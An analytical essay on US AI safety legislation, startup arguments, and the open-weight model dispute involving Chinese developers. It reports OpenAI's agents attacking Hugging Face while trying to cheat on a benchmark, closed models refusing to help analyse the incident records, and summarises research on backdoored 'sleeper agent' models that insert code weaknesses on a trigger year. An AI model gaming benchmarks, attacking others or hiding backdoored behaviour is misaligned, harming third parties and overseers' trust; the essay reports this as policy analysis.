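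Ramaswamy and his colleagues also use "startup" in two senses, and few companies fit both. When they describe who makes the best products, the word has to include OpenAI, which investors had valued at $157 billion the previous autumn, but in arguing against rules on model development they mean a company so small that it may have "no lawyer on staff".

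## How does the startup story shape AI safety regulation?

The first big American fight over an AI safety law took place in California in 2024, and both sides spent much of it arguing about startups. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model took on the same duties only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

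The developer of a covered model had to write a safety plan before training began, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It also had to take reasonable care to keep the model from causing "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million.

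### The founders SB 1047 did not cover

Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill as a threat to Little Tech. Y Combinator published a letter of opposition signed by more than a hundred young companies. They argued that the law would punish developers for what other people did with their models, that founders could go to prison over paperwork, and that the shutdown rule would in effect ban open models. Other opponents warned that a fixed computation threshold would cover more firms as computing got cheaper.

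Wiener replied to both firms in an open letter that July. He wrote that the criminal penalty applied only to people who knowingly lied to the government, and that the shutdown rule did not cover copies of a model that were no longer under the developer's control. He also pointed out that a startup unable to spend $100 million on one model had no obligations under the bill.

Wiener was right about the law's direct effect on startups, but the opponents had a better argument about its indirect effect. Most AI startups build on models that larger companies train. Nobody could say how likely it was that a big developer would stop releasing its models for fear of being sued, but if one did, the startups using them would suffer even though the law didn't cover them.

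Legislators changed the bill several times to meet such complaints. They removed an early clause covering any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, and they added the $100 million test. In August they deleted the criminal penalty and a proposed new regulator, and barred the attorney general from suing over bad safety practices unless harm had happened or was imminent.

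Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He mentioned the importance of California's AI companies, but his main objection was almost the reverse of the founders'. He objected that the bill would not have regulated smaller, specialized models, which he wrote "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

### What 10^26 operations cost

In 2024 a typical training chip was Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its advertised speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs about $140 million, so the bill's compute and cost tests then covered nearly the same models.

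Nvidia's later B200 chip is about two and a half times as fast at the same arithmetic. Developers can also train with shorter, less precise numbers, which roughly doubles the speed again. The laws count every operation equally, regardless of precision. The table assumes a rent of $4 an hour for the B200, but actual rents vary with the length of the contract.

| Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
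|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, $2 an hour | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $139 million | $14 million |
| B200, 16-bit, $4 an hour | 1 × 10^15 | 28 million | $111 million | $11 million |
| B200, 8-bit, $4 an hour | 2 × 10^15 | 14 million | $56 million | $6 million |

A training run of 10^26 operations can now cost well under $100 million. SB 1047 would have exempted the resulting model, because the bill required a model to exceed both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. Critics who expected the bill to cover smaller and smaller firms overlooked the cost threshold, which would have exempted increasingly large models as training costs fell.

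The warning is sound but premature for laws that use computation alone. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall by about 28 per cent a year, from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If costs kept falling at that rate, a firm with $10 million to spend on a run would reach the threshold in about 2032. The firm would also need money for staff, data and failed experiments, which together often cost more than the final run.

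The choice of threshold affects whether a law covers startups. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, a venture investor who had advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On the figures above, a run of that size costs $6 million to $14 million, which many venture-backed startups can afford, so Sacks had a point unless another test excluded them.

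### Why rules weigh more on small firms

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company, because any company needs a lawyer and an engineer to write a safety report. A cost of $1 million a year is 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million, but 0.01% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* makes this argument about disclosure rules, which it argues startups "cannot absorb" as large companies can.

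The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and applies to firms of almost every size. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, just after the law took effect. The websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers, so the market became more concentrated.

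The privacy gains may have been worth these losses, and some of the apps that vanished had few users. But a law can weaken small competitors without anyone intending it.

Exempting small firms has its own drawbacks. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms just below that size than just above it. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated that the share of the wage bill American employers spend on following regulations is highest at workplaces with about 500 employees.

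If AI laws follow the same pattern, exemptions will protect firms that have no lawyer, and the companies growing towards the threshold will be hit hardest. An AI developer might also stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations, much as some French firms stop hiring at 49 people.

### Later laws exempt small firms

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet and had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

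SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers above the threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Legislators left out the shutdown rule, the outside audits and the duty of reasonable care.

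New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

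The federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has three tiers based on developer size. Its sponsors present this as a way to spare small firms. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," co-sponsor Scott Franklin said, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table compares the main duties in the four measures.

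| Measure | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Reasonable care against critical harm, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Developers above 10^26 with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan |
| RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Developers above 10^26 with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan |
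| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Developers above 10^26 with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety plan, yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | All of the above, plus continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

The federal sponsors restored some of what the states had dropped. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill also describes a power that goes beyond SB 1047. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. An outside assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The sponsors may have found it easier to propose strong duties once they could say that only a handful of companies would bear them.

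The lowest tier has no revenue test. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million a day, which could destroy a small firm. Because fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, the U.S. House text also leaves it unclear whether a startup that slightly modifies someone else's very large model has "trained" a frontier model. The sponsors could easily clarify this.

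a16z accepts that Congress should set a transparency standard, but one with much less in it. Its roadmap would have developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages and formats it handles, and the terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act asks for much the same facts, plus the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk and whether outsiders took part. If the concern were only the cost of paperwork, one more section in a report about a model costing tens of millions of dollars would hardly matter.

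Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a developer would be exempt from the main duties of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, however much it spent on training. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, a model that came close to the best American models of the time. That is less than a twentieth of what a 10^26 run took on H100s. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies even more strongly to SB 53, which he signed.

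### Who would gain from a single rulebook?

The other way to help startups is to stop states from passing AI laws at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them. The Senate voted almost unanimously to drop the ban that July, after it had lost the support of many Republican governors as well as Democrats.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

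State laws do burden some small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, although states enacted only 131 of them. Many of the bills cover uses of AI such as hiring, and may apply even to a company with ten employees. The association also estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association assumes would come from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is weak evidence about startups.

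Frontier safety laws are different because a firm that trains no model above 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so overriding those laws would save it nothing. Yet the FRONTIER Act is meant to override them. The July summary lists SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law as targets, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The immediate savings would go to the largest developers.

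A federal standard could still be better than state laws if it were stronger. The sponsors' discussion draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft was worse than no law. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption a month later.

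In the process, the sponsors dropped the draft's protections for employees who report dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the omission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, notes that any member of the public could report an incident to the government, but an employee who did so could lose their job. Startups gain almost nothing from this omission, since few train frontier models.

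With the federal floor in Trahan's November revision, large developers would lose most of the benefit of a single rulebook, and small firms' position would barely change.

### Do large companies want these laws?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. The history of food inspection supports him in part. Large American meatpackers wanted federal inspection in the 1890s and 1900s because it reassured foreign buyers and because smaller rivals had been avoiding it. When Congress drafted the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, the packers resisted the provisions that would cost them money and got taxpayers to pay for inspection.

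Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though they would be expected to support it if they saw safety laws as a barrier against startups. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it, and Anthropic said after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta pressed for federal rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

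Most of the largest technology companies have sided with the venture firms on AI regulation. In November 2024, the heads of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy for startups that warned against burdensome regulation. This conflicts with the view that Big Tech wants strict rules that would hurt startups.

Anthropic is the difficult case. In 2025 Sacks accused it of frightening people in order to capture regulators, and a year later it was drafting federal legislation. But its leaked draft disappointed people who wanted strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that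 the company promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted.

Sacks and Hashim could both be right, since a bill can cover too many startups and still require too little of its author. Either way, the episode is a good reason to worry about regulatory capture. If Hashim is right, the remedy is a stronger law written by someone else, whereas repealing safety duties would give a company that sought weak rules most of what it wanted.

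The capture argument is more convincing against proposals to slow AI development. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading laboratories against rivals trying to catch up. Whether it would do so depends on its design. A limit that applied only above the leaders' current level would let rivals catch up, while a ban on all large training runs would preserve the leaders' advantage.

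### Does the law always come too late?

Opponents of safety laws often say that legislators cannot keep up with AI, so rules will be out of date when they take effect. Supporters often agree that the law lags behind, but conclude that legislators should hurry. In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm reject this shared premise. They call it the "law-lag narrative", a term from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff, and argue that governments have shaped AI all along. Many have published national AI strategies since 2017, funded research, given tax breaks and set up ethics committees. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies.

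Policymakers describe regulation as something that can help an industry grow. The proposed EU AI Act aimed to give people the confidence to use AI, and it specified where national authorities could not add their own rules. The American debate over preemption is a clear later example, since a federal ceiling on AI regulation may mainly prevent stricter state laws.

Doezema and Frahm overstate policymakers' role when they call ChatGPT the offspring of policymakers' breeding, since Microsoft paid for most of the work and few officials expected it. Governments can promote a technology for years and still know little about its dangers. Doezema and Frahm are more convincing when they argue that "too early to regulate" is seldom a neutral position, because by the time someone says it, the state has usually been helping the industry for a while.

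The regulation of American steamboats shows how legislators can learn. Boiler explosions were common in the early nineteenth century, and about 150 people died or went missing when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. Congress passed a safety law that year that required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". A second law in 1852 listed permitted boiler materials and required pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers. Local officials still enforced it unevenly, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service.

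The first boiler law's main faults were that it was vague and relied on inspectors who often knew little about boilers, not that it came early. SB 1047 left many details for officials and auditors to work out later, so it might have had the same problem. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors are meant to avoid this, but the government would first have to find people who understand the models and do not depend on the companies for work.

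The steamboat laws applied to a boiler no matter who owned it. The AI laws also take the owner's revenue into account, largely out of concern for startups. That is reasonable as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes how she and nine other members of Congress asked House leaders for urgent legislation in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a smaller company that hosts AI models. In that case a large developer was responsible and a startup was the victim, which supports putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

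The history of US drug safety law shows that a less prominent firm can cause serious harm. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and falsely labelled products but did not require manufacturers to test them for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, with no exemption for small manufacturers.

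## How do the stories shape the dispute over open-weight models?

In July 2026 a group of technology companies feared that the US government would restrict open-weight models. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched on 16 July and described as a rival to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Technology shares fell, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), and some officials in Washington talked of cracking down on Chinese AI. The companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which begins with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s.

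### The letter and who signed it

The signatories credit those pioneers with challenging the belief that software would advance only if companies controlled it tightly. Open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on, now supports most of the internet, and the signatories say it gave engineers a "shared foundation of knowledge". They conclude that the United States "now faces a similar choice" with AI. Their case has all three parts of a historical argument (an origin claim, a causal claim and a transfer claim), but its heroes are a community of programmers rather than startups or the state.

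The signatories say startups would benefit because they could build on models they could not afford to train. Near the end, the signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

The first version that Microsoft and its partners published had 25 signatories. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had fought SB 1047 in the name of startups, signed alongside Meta, IBM, Nvidia, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was not among them, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only frontier laboratory that declined.

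How a company makes money is a fair guide to its position on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more models are in use, whereas Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run. OpenAI is in the same business as Anthropic but signed anyway, perhaps because signing did not commit a company to releasing anything.

Willison thinks the letter is an attempt to prevent a ban, and that worrying about one is reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could switch off a model that customers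 already had on their own computers. This may be both the main attraction of open weights for customers and their main danger for a government.

Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition but would do nothing about a foreign army or a terrorist. He wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale copying of American models, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

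Testing requirements could still keep some open models off the market. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can monitor users and block dangerous requests. The developer of an open model has fewer ways to fix the problem and might have to withhold the weights.

### Who built open-source software?

The letter's history is broadly right but leaves out a lot. The phrase "open source" dates from 1998, and some of the people who shared code in the 1980s thought they were defending an old habit. Computer makers had commonly given customers the source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, but in the 1970s and 1980s more companies began to sell software as a product and keep the code secret.

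The US government funded one of the most important early projects. Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories created the operating system Unix in 1969. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix cheaply to universities, along with the source code. In 1980 DARPA began paying a group at the University of California, Berkeley to improve Unix, partly so that its researchers would use a common system. The version that Berkeley released in 1983 included the internet's communication rules and helped spread them. In 1989 the university published its networking code under a licence that let anyone reuse it, including companies that kept their own changes secret.

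The leading web server, the program that sends pages to browsers, also had a public origin. Rob McCool wrote it at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, the Illinois centre that produced Mosaic. McCool left in 1994 and development stalled. Website managers who depended on the program had been emailing each other fixes, and in 1995 eight of them combined them into a new version called Apache. Within about a year more websites used Apache than any other server.

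Volunteers matter most in the history of GNU and Linux. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's AI laboratory, which ARPA had funded for years, started GNU in 1984 to write a free replacement for Unix. He resigned first so that MIT could not claim the code, though the laboratory let him keep using its computers. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, wrote the core of an operating system on his own PC and posted it online. Strangers improved it, and together with GNU's tools it made a complete system that no agency or company had asked for.

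Large companies joined later. IBM began supporting Apache in 1998 and promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. By the 2010s, the Linux Foundation estimated that paid developers did more than 80 per cent of the work on the Linux kernel. Companies that competed in other products found it cheaper to share the cost of software that none of them needed to sell.

Apache is good evidence for the letter's causal claim, because the web server would probably have died if its users had not had the code. But the full history includes universities, a defence agency and a giant monopoly as well as rebels, and it supports the request for public investment better than the letter's shorter version does.

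### Does the lesson carry over from code to weights?

Open code lets outsiders look for flaws, but it does not guarantee that anyone will. In 2014 researchers found a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The bug had been there for two years, and very few people had been paid to look. Once programmers knew about it, they could see which lines were faulty and why.

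Nobody can tell how a model will respond to a given request by reading its weights. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it.

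Having the weights still helps outsiders a great deal. They can measure what happens inside the model, run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission, and rely on a version the developer cannot change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some safety research, including part of its own, is impossible without them. But developers usually publish weights without the full training code or data, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, so outsiders cannot check what went into the model or rebuild it. For this reason the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided in 2024 that weights alone do not make an AI model open source.

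The comparison is weakest on repair. The OpenSSL team released a fix for Heartbleed on the day the bug became public, and people who ran websites had good reason to install it because the bug put their customers at risk. Similarly, if a model writes bad code or gets facts wrong, its developer can publish a better version and most users will switch. But if the flaw is that the model will help someone break into a hospital's computers, anyone who wants that help will keep the old copy. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they do not explain how the open-source method of finding and fixing flaws would work when users want to keep them.

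Open-weight models also cost far more to develop than Linux did. Torvalds needed only a PC to start Linux, and thousands of people could each improve a small part of it. Moonshot raised about $6 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Even running K3 is expensive. At one byte per number, its weights would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

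Apache's users could take over when McCool left. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, its users could keep adapting the last version, but they could not train the next one. For new models, they depend on the company's generosity, or on its belief that giving models away is good business.

The letter's economic claims carry over much better. A small firm can adapt an open model to its own work, keep its data at home and choose among many hosting companies, much as it can with Linux. Competition among hosts pushes hosting prices towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains.

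### Does openness help attackers or defenders more?

The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. An incident that month supports their argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark, and when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records, the commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face used open models on its own computers instead, Axios reports.

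Closed models caused the damage and open ones helped to clean it up. This is a strong example, but developers of closed models could also have solved the second problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses fewer requests. The advantage of open weights is that defenders can use them without being verified first.

The case against releasing a model's weights is that the release cannot be undone. UK AISI notes that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) applies the same point to the European Union's AI rules, many of which assume that the developer stays in control. It recommends regulating particular dangerous capabilities instead of whole models.

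Amodei doubts that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, someone with a sufficiently capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A defender who finds a software flaw first can fix it, but can't do the same with a weakness in human immunity. The balance between attack and defence therefore depends on the subject, and testers have mostly published evidence about hacking, which is of little use for judging biology.

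Closed models have been ahead so far, which gives defenders some time to prepare. UK AISI measured the gap by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. It used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the long attacks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. UK AISI concluded that leading open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

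The estimate covers only hacking, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI in general. UK AISI considers the figure for long attacks less reliable because it has fewer tests of them. It also warns that two closed models released in April 2026 had improved unusually fast, and that nobody knows how soon an open model will match them.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the best American models in tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.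 On 41 tasks that required turning a known weakness into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have found those models less helpful for an attack. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, which makes the result a poor guide to well-protected companies, but many small organisations are not well protected.

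Price also matters, because an attacker with a modest budget could make many attempts with a cheap model. UK AISI calculated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable.

### Is DeepSeek a small firm or a state project?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, shocked investors in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones. Early accounts presented it as the side project of a hedge fund that had spent only $6 million. CyberScoop points out that the figure covered a final training run, not the much larger costs before it. The hedge fund, High-Flyer, was also a wealthy parent company that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China.

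The rest of the small-firm account holds up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company entirely from High-Flyer and took no outside money until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Many people concluded that export controls on chips had failed, since a small Chinese company had managed without the best ones. But in 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the problem and that the bans on advanced chips were.

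American companies and politicians soon told the opposite story. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It argued that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data or tamper with its models. This is a good reason to think that the state could control DeepSeek, but it does not show that the state did so. OpenAI proposed that friendly countries ban Chinese equipment and models that violate privacy or create security risks.

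OpenAI also used a story about state-led AI development in China to argue for less regulation at home. It said state AI laws such as SB 1047 would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so the federal government should shield American developers, including OpenAI, from them.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood wrote to 47 governors and the mayor of Washington asking them to ban DeepSeek from government devices (Inside Government Contracts, *March 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration*, 2025). In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to the Communist Party (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee also alleged that DeepSeek had "significant" ties to the Chinese state through hardware distributors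 and a research institute, Zhejiang Lab (Claims Journal, *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*, 2025).

The complaint about data applies to DeepSeek's own app. A company that runs the weights on its own computers sends DeepSeek no data. It still gets a model whose developer had to follow Chinese censorship rules, and Webster notes that some political discipline is built into the weights. Banning the app would therefore address a different problem than banning the weights.

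When DeepSeek first sought outside money, journalists expected the state to lead. In May, Lazarus (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that the money had come from the Chinese government, through its fund for chipmakers. But the chip fund did not lead the deal that closed in June, and Liang himself put in about 20 billion of some 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that Tencent added 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and a different state fund, for AI, 1 billion, or about 2 per cent.

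Only the state AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no voting rights and cannot withdraw it for five years. The state fund's 2 per cent share is too small to finance the company, but the fund got an exception that Tencent could not get, which suggests that the government's wishes matter more than its money.

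### Whose achievement was Kimi K3?

Moonshot fits the startup story on paper. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 after doing research at Carnegie Mellon, Google and Meta. Alibaba led a $1 billion investment a year later, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. In May 2026, state-owned China Mobile and several other investors together put in more than $2 billion.

Moonshot relied on a big company for computers, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot trained K3 on about 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud. Sources identified the chips as H200s, but Alibaba denied this without saying which chips they were. K3 then outperformed Alibaba's own models.

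The Chinese government seems to have had little to do with designing Moonshot's K3. It influences the company mostly by granting or withholding permission, including over who may own it. In late April, according to Lazarus, China's economic planners told Moonshot and two other companies not to accept American investment without approval. Moonshot also had to move its legal home from abroad to China before it could list its shares in Hong Kong.

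Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers, possibly in Thailand, and of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If true, both accusations would also undercut the startup story. According to CyberScoop, he said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable on a large scale while switching between accounts and routes to avoid detection. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of opening over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanging more than 16 million messages with its models, according to The Brussels Times' *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI*.

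Neither Kratsios nor Anthropic is neutral, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. If the accusations are right, K3 is weaker evidence of what a small firm can do alone, and the chip controls slowed Moonshot enough to make cheating worthwhile, which is Amodei's argument for tightening them.

The two stories lead to different policies, but the safety problem is the same in both. K3 can complete the same simulated attack whoever paid for it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, and a safety test would detect such a weakness in an American model just as easily.

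### Bans, copying and Beijing's own choice

The Trump administration tried to treat openness and China as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios praised legitimate distillation as part of "this open innovation ecosystem" and condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. The signatories of the July letter had made nearly the same distinction, presenting distillation as part of the open-source tradition of learning from others' work. The comparison with open source is loose, because open-source programmers chose to share their code, unlike Anthropic with Fable.

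Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The department began to investigate how Chinese companies get American chips, but an official quoted by Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* called talks about listing Moonshot preliminary. Listing would hurt the company's business but would not remove K3 from the computers of people who had downloaded it since Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

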